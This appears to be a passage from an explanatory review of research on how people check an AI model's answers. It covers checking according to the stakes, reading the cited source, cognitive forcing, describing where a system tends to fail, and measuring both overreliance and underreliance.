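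These patterns might one day let software warn a user at the right moment. They don't show that reading the instructions first would make a careless user more careful, because people who were tired or in a hurry would probably both skip the instructions and miss the errors.

### Which advice holds up?

It is sound advice to decide what to check based on the stakes, although this rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. It is also sound advice to open a source and find the sentence that supports the claim. A user who only notices that an answer has links may feel reassured but hasn't learned whether the sources support it. If a source may have copied the same false claim, it is better to check with one that has separate access to the facts, such as a pharmacist, an official register or the original document.

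An assistant's explanation helps a person decide whether to believe its answer if they can check the steps, for example by redoing a calculation or comparing two population figures. Otherwise, asking for an explanation is a poor way to decide, because explanations make people more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. No evidence supports judging an answer by how confident, friendly or detailed it sounds.

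The advice to form an opinion before reading the assistant's answer has some support. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", in which an interface makes people think about a decision instead of simply accepting the AI's suggestion, among the few methods that improved appropriate reliance. However, it takes effort. Zheng and colleagues note that people tend to like such interfaces less, and Liu and colleagues warn that they can lead people to reject good advice. Forming an opinion first makes sense for an important decision, but not for every question.

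Designers have better options than a permanent notice that AI can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found promising results for descriptions of where a system tends to fail, which helped people verify errors and rely appropriately across three kinds of task. For example, an assistant might warn that it often gets the opening dates of small museums wrong. This would raise the user's estimate of *p* only for answers of that kind. Links to the exact passage that supports each claim would also help, by making checks easier and more likely to succeed.

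After asking clarifying questions, an assistant could list the user's requirements next to its plan and show how the plan meets each one. None of these studies tested this, and the list could contain errors, but it would draw attention to the requirements people tended to overlook.

Any such change needs testing with both right and wrong answers, in realistic proportions. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance separately but only 8 measured underreliance. Suppose a new warning cuts acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 30% and acceptance of right answers from 90% to 85%. In an experiment where half of the answers are wrong, people would make five more correct decisions per 200 answers. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, they would reject one more wrong answer per 200 but also about ten more right ones.
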